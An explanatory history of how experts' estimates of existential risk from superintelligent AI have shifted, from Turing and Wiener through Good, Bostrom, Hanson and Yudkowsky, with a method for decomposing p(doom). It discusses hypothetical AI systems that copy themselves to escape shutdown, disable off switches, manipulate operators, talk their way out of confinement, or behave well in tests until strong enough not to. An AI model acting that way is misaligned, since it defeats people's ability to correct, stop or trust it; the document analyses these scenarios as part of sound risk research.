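# How economists and technologists have changed their views on the risk from superintelligent AI

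## Terms, and how to tell when an expert has changed position

Since 1950, experts in computing and economics have disagreed about whether machines more capable than people could destroy humanity or take away its control over its future. Some who once dismissed the idea now give it a sizeable probability. Others have seen much the same evidence and remain sceptical, and a few have become less worried. For most of that time the argument stayed among specialists, but it reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then discovered that AI researchers routinely put numbers on the chance of human extinction.

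Those numbers are hard to compare. Two people who both say 10% may have different events or deadlines in mind, or may be making different assumptions. The same problem arises when one person says 1% one year and 6% a few years later.

### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of intellectual tasks. A single AGI system could do the desk work of an accountant, a translator and a chemist about as well as people in those jobs. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A system that outdid the best chemists, generals and diplomats in their own fields would qualify, but a chess program that beats every human does not, because it can only play chess.

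Definitions of AGI differ enough that an expert could sensibly give quite different dates for two of them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and defined AGI for them as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. That is a far higher bar in science than matching people in general.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. For example, a company's model might design the next model, run the experiments and supervise the training, and the new model would then repeat the process faster. An intelligence explosion is the very fast growth in capability that this loop might cause, such as ten years of ordinary progress in one year. The loop could also run without causing an explosion if each improvement were harder to find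 than the last.

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Collecting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward during training, so training did not favor one goal over the other.

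Loss of control is when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its developers cannot reach and keep running there after they try to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that this requires. The system must have abilities that could undermine human control, it must have a tendency to use them that way, and somebody must deploy it where it has the access to do harm. The coin agent lacks the abilities and the access. In a slower, passive version of loss of control, no system resists anybody, but people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

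Even "loss of control" has no settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, expert statements and research papers and found no consensus. Some definitions require that there be no clear way to regain control, but a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes an AI system behaving contrary to its instructions, which chatbots have done for years. Stix and colleagues propose a scale that runs from "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain) through "bounded" loss of control (great damage, containable with great difficulty) to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, as extinction would be. An expert who "expects loss of control" could mean any point on this scale.

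Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. People could lose that potential while still alive if AI systems permanently held all the power. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover. A pandemic designed with AI's help that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

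Finally, p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but people use the term loosely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined it as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Fifteen months later, Axios described "doom" as a catch-all that also included people using AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. Of the figures from company staff then in circulation, one was for human extinction within a decade and another was for things going "really, really badly", with no deadline. People also interpret the same number differently. Inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside hear it as they would a 10% chance that the plane they were boarding would crash.

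### Splitting the number into three factors

The central worry is that a superintelligence escapes human control and causes extinction. An estimate of this risk is much easier to understand when split into three probabilities: the chance that superintelligence arrives by some date, the chance that people lose control of it if it arrives, and the chance of extinction if they do. Multiplying them gives the overall risk by that date.

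Suppose an expert puts these three probabilities at 10%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to 1%. A few years later, AI has advanced faster than the expert expected, so they raise the first to 60% and leave the other two alone. The product is now 6%. The expert sounds six times more worried, but their view on whether people can control such a machine hasn't changed.

| Arrival by the date | Loss of control, if it arrives | Extinction, if control is lost | Overall risk |
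|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 60% | about 3% | 50% | 1% |

In the second-to-last row, the chance that superintelligence arrives stays at 10%, so even complete certainty that control would fail brings the total only to 5%. An expert can therefore give a low overall number and still hold a very grim view of the technology. In the last row, the total stays at 1% even though the expert now thinks superintelligence is six times more likely to arrive and failure to control it is about six times less likely. A reader who looked only at the total would miss both changes.

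Carlsmith did this kind of calculation with six factors and a deadline of 2070. His probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions have been met, were: 65% that it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power; 80% that there are strong incentives to build them; 40% that systems which would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use; 65% that some of them then do over a trillion dollars of damage; 40% that this grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity; and 95% that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. A shorter version with three factors (65%, 35% and 20%) gives about the same result.

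Carlsmith lists the known weaknesses of multiplying probabilities like this. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, so they may rate the later ones too low. They are reluctant to write 99% for anything, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate. Catastrophe could also happen in a way that the listed steps don't cover. Giving a single intuitive estimate doesn't solve these problems, because it only hides the steps.

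The factors in the worked example are not really independent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats when superintelligence will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe as separate questions, but then has to consider how quickly alignment research would reduce the danger. If that research helps at all, an earlier arrival leaves less time for it, so the second factor should rise with the first. An expert who moves arrival from 10% to 60% and leaves the second factor at 20% is implicitly assuming, perhaps correctly, that the lost years of research would not have made much difference.

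The third factor also depends on what counts as a bad outcome. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that power-seeking AI systems would permanently disempower humanity from the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. For someone who counts only deaths, the last factor may be well below Carlsmith's 95%. The split leaves out misuse, since a terrorist with a powerful and perfectly obedient AI system has not lost control of it.

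Public remarks that sound like forecasts often cover only one of these factors. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, warned that if people build superintelligence before alignment becomes more reliable, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" (Axios). That is a high estimate for the second factor, but only under the condition he states. The warning includes no date, and on the third factor he said only that "most people could die". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, called the underlying risk "pretty high" but also called himself an optimist, because he expects humanity to rally as the danger grows (Axios). These views are consistent, because the risk he calls "pretty high" is the risk if nobody reacts, and his optimism is about the risk after people have reacted.

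### Four changes that look alike

An apparent change of mind can, first, be a changed probability in the strict sense, where the person now thinks control is harder to keep, or its loss more deadly, than before. Carlsmith published the 5% estimate in April 2021 and added a note in May 2022 that it had risen above 10%. With the original six numbers, complete certainty about arrival would have raised the product only to about 8%, which suggests that at least one of the later probabilities rose too. This is weak evidence, because Carlsmith had already said that a percentage point or two should be added for scenarios outside the argument, and that the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood. A change from 5% to just over 10% is not far outside that range.

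A changed arrival date is probably the easiest thing to mistake for a changed view of the risk. Yoshua Bengio, in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, dates his own turn to the arrival of ChatGPT, when he realised that things were moving much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. That realisation about speed may well have led him to think again about control, but it doesn't imply that he did. Deadlines add to the confusion, because if someone's best guess for superintelligence moves from 2080 to 2050, their estimate of the risk by 2070 jumps, while their estimate of the risk at any time may stay the same. The period covered by "within the next ten years" also changes with the date of the statement, from 2020 to 2030 if someone says it in 2020 to 2026 to 2036 if they repeat it in 2026.

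Experts also change their definitions. A researcher might have said in 2015 that AGI was fifty years away, meaning a machine that could do anything a person can, and now say it is five years away, meaning a machine that can do most office work. That researcher has changed the definition as well as the forecast. Someone who once used "doom" to mean extinction, and now also uses it for a terrible pandemic, has changed the definition too.

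An expert who seems to have changed position may have held the same view all along and only now be stating it publicly. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a range of 1% to 10% for the chance of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence within a hundred years. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter compared this range with a guess they had made the same year. They had guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance that unsolved safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the future's value above 10%. This is thin evidence, since it rests on one person's reading of private correspondence, and the two questions are not the same. But if the guess is even roughly right, a historian who compared the published 2017 range with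 the same researchers' later public statements would mistake what was mostly greater candour for growing alarm.

### What statements, surveys and letters can show

A person's own dated statements are the best evidence of a change, provided there are at least two and they concern the same outcome, deadline and conditions. They can also give the reason for the change, which no other source does reliably. But two different figures from the same person don't always show a change. Axios gives the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, while *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a campaign page from If Anyone Builds It, gives it as "more than 50 percent" in 2024. The higher figure is Hinton's own impression and the lower one is what is left after he gives weight to colleagues who see less danger, so he can hold both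 at the same time.

Surveys include experts who never give interviews, and they show how widely experts disagree. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey that asked how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. With answers this spread out, it is badly misleading to give the median alone as the profession's view.

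A survey usually cannot show whether anyone has changed their mind. Unless the organisers go back to the same people, a higher median in a later year may only mean that different people answered. Field emailed 1,090 experts and about one in ten replied, so the views of the rest are unknown. Answers also depend on wording. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The survey is more useful for showing which beliefs occur together. Respondents fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as a potentially uncontrollable agent, and the least worried tended to know least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek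 the same useful things, such as their own survival. A single survey cannot show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to read the arguments.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when people have read each other's work. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, the programs behind chatbots, and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among the researchers. But these should not be counted as 241 independent opinions, because nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and the models had probably absorbed published estimates in training. Human estimates can have the same problem. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about these questions are "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them".

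An open letter is weak evidence of what someone believes and better evidence of what they will say in public. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of AI wiping out humanity, as with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both honestly sign it. A signature shows that a named person publicly accepted a particular wording on a particular date, but not their probability, expected date or reasons. A missing name tells us almost nothing, since people may not sign because they disagree with one word, their employer objects, or they never read the email.

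### Economists and technologists

In this report, an economist is someone whose training or main work is in economics, whether at a university, a central bank or a company. "Technologist" covers computer scientists, engineers and safety researchers who study or build AI, as well as the founders and executives of the companies that sell it. Philosophers such as Ord and professional forecasters belong to neither group, though economists and technologists both borrow their arguments.

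Technologists see failures such as the coin agent's early, and some work with systems that the public has not yet seen. They are therefore better placed to judge whether a given ability is near and how training goes wrong. They are less well placed to judge what happens after a system leaves the laboratory, and many have a financial or career interest in the answer. They also disagree with one another. In Field's survey, safety researchers knew more than their colleagues about theories of AI risk and somewhat less about standard machine learning.

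Economists ask whether a new ability is worth its cost, what else has to change before firms can use it, and who bears the losses when it goes wrong. Some of the most important steps in the argument for alarm are economic claims. One is Carlsmith's 80% for strong incentives. Another is the worry that a company that spends more on safety will fall behind a rival that spends less, while the worst of the damage falls on third parties. Economists also disagree about the size of AI's effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes part of that disagreement to different views on whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, which is a question about the first factor.

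Economists may go wrong when they reason from earlier technologies, because none of those had aims. Carlsmith gives the example of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up or contain but is not *trying* to spread. An economic model that fits the steam engine and the computer could leave out that difference completely. Technologists can focus so much on this difference that they forget to ask who would buy the AI, and what for.

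## 1950 to 2009: early warnings and why most experts set them aside

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, asked in a 1950 paper whether machines could think. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) considered what would happen if they could. He said thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

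That is nearly all of Turing's argument. He gave a reason to expect machines to become cleverer than people, but he didn't explain why they would want control or how they would get it. For that he simply pointed to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, in which a people destroy their machines for fear of being overtaken.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained how machines could be dangerous without wanting anything. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he first argued that people may understand what a fast machine is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. In the same way, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however good the brakes are.

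Speed is dangerous if a machine has the wrong goal, and Wiener thought machines would often have the wrong goal because they follow instructions literally. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, it may bankrupt him with bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

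Wiener's main evidence that machines could surprise their makers was a checkers program. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat the man who wrote it, and Wiener concluded that makers no longer have fully effective control of such machines. That overstates the case, since the programmer could still switch the program off.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known program of this kind, published a refutation in *Science* that September. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that it has no will and that, apart from malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have, in his view, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

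This is a better reply to Turing than to Wiener, whose bottle factory also has no will but ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" even allow for this danger, because a machine could derive a step that its programmer never thought of and would have forbidden. Samuel's own program was also evidence against his slogan. Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, later wrote that the program's skill had helped to discredit the cruder versions of "you only get out what you put in".

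Wiener's own position had changed over time. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an unpublished 1949 essay in which he was already warning that machines would do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. Yet in 1952 he saw no great harm in computers. Samuel (1981), commenting on Wiener's 1952 paper, attributed this to his belief that computers would always be far simpler than the brain and therefore severely limited. By 1960 Wiener had seen machines learn. He had probably revised his view of what machines could do more than his view of how hard it is to give them the right purpose.

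Samuel never accepted Wiener's warnings. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". By 1981 he confidently expected computers to enter many fields that Wiener had thought closed to them, but he still described Wiener's fears as "largely unjustified" and close to paranoid. IBM's commercial interest in reassuring the public in 1960 can't fully explain Samuel's view, because he still held it long after he had left the company for Stanford.

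### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, supplied the argument that most later writers started from. His 1965 paper, which Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes at length, goes like this:

1. An "ultraintelligent machine" is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. (This is roughly what "superintelligence" means today.)
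2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

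The first three steps are hard to fault because they follow mostly from the definition. The fourth step assumes, though Good did not say so, that improvements don't get harder to find too quickly. If the first machine takes two years to design a successor, the successor takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on, any number of generations fits into four years. But if the first redesign makes the machine 10% more able, the second adds 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, its ability levels off about 21% above where it began. By writing "unquestionably", Good assumed that the real world is more like the first case.

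The step also holds only if design is what limits progress. If the slow part is building chip factories or running experiments, even a brilliant designer will spend most of its time waiting. A machine that outperforms any single person may also not outperform the thousands of engineers who already work on computers together, although copying the machine might close that gap.

Good tried to defend the assumption that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth building. B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This assumes that adding hardware greatly increases intelligence, which nobody could test in 1965.

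Good may have assumed more than he needed to. The safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, introducing a later analysis in *New report*, called ultraintelligence "probably much too strong" as a starting point. A machine that was good at AI research and mediocre at everything else might be enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

Good took the problem of control seriously, although writers who quote him often leave out his condition that the machine be docile. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012), collects several of his remarks on the problem. In 1959 Good wrote that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he wrote that an off switch might not help, because the machine could recommend well-paid operators who had no wish to turn it off, then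 replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the problem and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

According to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also changed his mind about whether building one would be a good thing. He opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a biographical note of 1998, which Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He argued that international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over, and he offered no new evidence about computers.

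### What computer scientists thought in 1972

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the earliest known poll on these questions, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human, and when significant industrial spin-off would come. They also judged whether success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life or cause it to atrophy (most said enhance), and how great the risk was of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines.

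Hardly anyone expected human-level machines in less than 20 years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the answers as divided roughly equally between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. About half of those who replied called the risk of takeover "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

About half of those who answered Michie's question in 1972 did not dismiss the risk of AI takeover. The result is rough, because Michie did not report how many people skipped the question, and "substantial" could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. The question also had no deadline, so respondents could believe that takeover was a serious risk but two generations away, which would help explain why so few of them did anything about it.

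A small conference that June shows the same attitude. Michie brought ten men, nearly all of them AI researchers, to Lake Como to discuss the social effects of their work. Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. The men listed risks that are still familiar, including loss of control over systems too complex to understand, tools for "political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat international competition. They then signed a statement that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, but they made no commitments.

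John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", told colleagues it was "too early to speculate". He accepted much of the case for alarm, including that machines could probably surpass people in every way and that a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. But he thought some fundamental discoveries were still missing and might take five years or five hundred. He also thought machines would not seek power unless somebody made the effort to program them to. He made one exception, for self-improving systems that nobody understood. For example, a machine built to get its designer to press a reward button might control the designer if that was easier than pleasing him.

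Powell argues that the "too early" argument was disingenuous, and that the researchers' own optimism and worries about funding lay behind it. The funding explanation fits Michie fairly well. In 1971 he proposed a meeting about threats, but the agenda grew to include benefits as a government review by the mathematician James Lighthill put funding for Michie's laboratory at risk. Still, Michie planned follow-up meetings for 1974, 1975 and 1976, and failed each time to find enough money and participants. The funding explanation fits McCarthy less well, since his reasons make sense without it.

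### Vinge, Joy and Posner

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave Good's "intelligence explosion" the name most people came to know it by, the "singularity". In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that machines more intelligent than humans would bring a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, and that people could not predict what would happen after it.

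Vinge also argued that keeping such a machine locked up would not work. He compared it to a person confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He did not expect governments to stop the work either, because any country that banned it would leave the advantage to another. Good gave much the same reason five years later. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

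Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, is an early example of a technologist who publicly changed his mind. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his anxiety to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Joy had expected computers to stop improving quickly around 2010, when chips would reach physical limits. Progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that they could keep improving until 2030 and become about a million times more powerful, which changed his view of when dangerous machines might arrive. He most feared self-replication in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because a self-copying machine can spread, unlike a bomb, which explodes once. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous research. Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines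 and oversight instead.

Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading scholar of law and economics, discussed superintelligent machines in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He listed them alongside asteroids, engineered diseases and particle accelerator accidents, and asked how much a society should pay to avoid such things. To answer this, he multiplied the loss by its probability. If human extinction would cost $600 trillion, which he thought a conservative figure, and an experiment has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it each year, the expected cost is $60 million a year. A government should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk.

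This was a new kind of argument for taking the subject seriously, because it could persuade even people who thought disaster very unlikely. But it depended on having a reliable estimate of the probability. Physicists could at least set limits on the danger from an accelerator, while nobody had a comparable way to estimate the danger from AI.

### Hanson's model of growth with machine labour

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked how machine workers would affect growth and wages, and did not address takeover. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), he started from a standard growth model and had machines do more and more of the jobs.

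In ordinary growth models, workers are the bottleneck. Suppose output depends on capital, labour and land with weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 (these figures are only for illustration):

output = capital^0.3 × labour^0.6 × land^0.1

If investors double the number of factories and machines but the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 23%. But if machines can do the workers' jobs, investors can double labour as well, and output rises by 87%. They can then reinvest the proceeds in more machines, and growth is no longer limited by the time it takes people to have and raise children.

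Wages rise at first because computers are expensive and do only the jobs they are best at, which makes the people who do the remaining work more productive. Once computers are cheap enough to do nearly everything, no employer will pay a person more than the price of a machine that does the same job, so wages fall as fast as computer prices. Meanwhile, the economy grows at least ten times faster. People who own shares or land become very rich, while those who live on their wages could be ruined, even though the machines follow their instructions.

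Hanson returned to the subject in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), which explains why most inventions, however brilliant, barely affect overall growth. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one makes the whole only slightly better. To speed up the whole economy, an invention has to improve something that almost everything depends on, and labour is the obvious candidate. Hanson noted that growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry. Another jump of similar size would make the world economy double in weeks instead of every 15 years or so. Two earlier jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and the pattern alone doesn't show that machines will cause a third.

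### The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about who would benefit from an intelligence explosion. Both thought machines could eventually transform the world.

Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to pull far ahead of all others, on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Human researchers can improve their tools but can't redesign their own brains, whereas an AI that rewrites itself would improve its own ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky thought this process would probably either stall or accelerate rapidly, because steady progress at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. If one system got that far ahead so quickly, its goals would determine everyone's future, and people would have no second chance to set them.

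Hanson objected that most innovation has come from many small improvements, and that even the largest ones spread because their owners sell them, rivals copy them and employees change jobs. A lone project would be competing with the whole world economy, whose members trade with one another. He also thought intelligence depends less on a few deep principles than on a vast stock of detailed knowledge, which no small team could gather quickly on its own.

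The two positions lead to different expectations:

| | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | One far ahead of the rest | Many, none far ahead for long |
| Source of progress | A few deep insights into how minds work | A large stock of knowledge and many small improvements |
| Signs beforehand | Perhaps very few | Rising investment, then faster growth across the economy |
| Who holds power afterwards | Whoever, or whatever, controls the first system | Many owners and many machines |

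So far, events have favoured Hanson on the first row, since several companies have stayed fairly close together at the front. The evidence on the second row is more mixed. Today's language models do depend on enormous amounts of knowledge, but they absorb it through one general learning method. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, and that approach lost to general learning. There is only early evidence on the central question, which is what happens once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Hanson's critics can fairly argue that one company could still pull ahead once its AI can improve itself.

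Yudkowsky later recast the dispute as a question about returns, meaning how much extra ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself. Good's fourth step lacks a premise about these returns. Economists know how to study this question, but very few of them did in 2008.

### The 2008–09 panel of AI researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional body, took up these ideas in the same year. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a panel of leading researchers, which met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The organizers chose Asilomar because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering.

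The panel's interim report, published that August, recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Horvitz told *The New York Times* that some technologists were offering "almost religious visions", and he felt computer scientists should respond.

The report recommended telling the public why scientists felt comfortable about the radical scenarios, but did not explain why in any detail. It treated these scenarios as the work of futurists and science-fiction authors, and some panellists complained that nobody had defined "intelligence explosion" well enough to study it. The panel also had more immediate problems to discuss, such as criminals using AI and machines making decisions without a person involved. A panellist might have had in mind the diminishing returns that Hanson described, or how badly the AI of 2009 did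 at tasks a small child finds easy.

Even so, the panel called for more work on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Wiener had wanted something similar in 1960. The report gave no probability or date for an intelligence explosion, so readers cannot tell whether the panellists thought one was impossible or just too far off to worry about.

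## 2010 to 2017: the first surveys and open letters on AI risk

Turing and Good had given reasons to expect machines cleverer than people, but neither explained why such machines would seek power. McCarthy thought they wouldn't unless somebody programmed them to. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known answer to this objection in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Bostrom's argument

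Bostrom made two claims about goals. The first, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at finding means to an end. A chemist can work on vaccines or on nerve gas, and learning more chemistry doesn't determine which. Similarly, a superintelligence might care only about making paper clips, and carry on even if it understood that people find this absurd. If Bostrom is right, nobody can assume that a machine able to outwit us would also be kind.

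The second claim is instrumental convergence. Almost any final goal gives a system reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being shut down. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had made a similar argument in 2008. Suppose a machine's only goal is to compute digits of pi. It would compute a trillion digits this year if left on, but there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before it starts. Its expected total is 900 billion digits, which rises to a trillion if it can disable the switch. The same calculation applies if its goal is to make paper clips or cure patients, and a similar one shows why it would have reason to acquire more computers.

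Good's intelligence explosion makes this dangerous, because it would produce a machine far better than people at acting on these reasons. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), by two advocates of safety research, stressed that people would die as a side effect of whatever the machine was doing, even if it never "woke up" and hated them. Bostrom added that a weak machine would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough not to, so good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of good goals.

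The argument has gaps. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and engineers will build only some of those. Convergence gives a machine a reason to disable its off switch, but other reasons can outweigh it. If trying to disable the switch carries a 20% chance that the operators notice and shut it down, the pi machine's expected output from trying is only 800 billion digits, so it does better to leave the switch alone. Bostrom could reply that a superintelligence would hardly ever get caught, but then the argument depends on a very large gap in ability between the machine and its operators. A machine with a small, easily finished task also seems to have little use for the world's resources. Bostrom answered that a machine told to make exactly a million paper clips might never stop checking its count.

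### Public alarm and the researchers' replies

The physicist Stephen Hawking was worried about AI before Bostrom's book came out. In May 2014 he published a newspaper article with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. They wrote that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all", in a passage reprinted in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015). Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book, which became a bestseller, in August 2014. In January 2015 Bill Gates said he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

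Many AI researchers were irritated. Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft engineer, pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that Hawking, Musk and Gates had never worked substantially on AI. That is a fair reason not to treat them as authorities, but it doesn't address the argument, which Russell also took seriously.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply. He said he didn't worry about the risk from superintelligent AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, includes the line without Ng's name. Ng's point was about timing, since Mars might one day be overcrowded but nobody can do much about that before anyone has landed there.

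Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had led MIT's AI laboratory, argued in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years. He thought people saw rapid progress at narrow skills, such as recognising images, and mistook it for progress towards a machine with a will of its own. He may have been right about that, but the pi machine could be dangerous without malevolence or anything much like a will.

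Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, was at a dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house where the Facebook guests tried to talk Musk out of his fears. LeCun recalled in The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) that Musk answered, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous". In 2016 LeCun explained his own confidence by arguing that evolution built jealousy, violence and the urge to hoard resources into people, but that machines will not have such drives unless somebody builds them in. He has largely kept to this argument since.

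This was McCarthy's old objection with evolution added, and of these replies it came closest to addressing Bostrom's actual claim. LeCun was right that a machine need not inherit an urge to dominate, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on one. His hypothetical machine would acquire more computers because they help with its task, just as a person who doesn't love money still needs it to build a hospital. To answer Bostrom, LeCun had to show that developers could give machines goals that such steps wouldn't serve, or could correct badly chosen goals in time. He expected that they could, but Bostrom thought they might get only one try.

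Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, objected that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". A system can be very good at answering questions without being free to act on the answers. This weakens the case for alarm, as long as developers choose to build systems without that freedom. Their choice depends partly on economics, since an assistant that can book a flight is worth more than one that can only recommend it.

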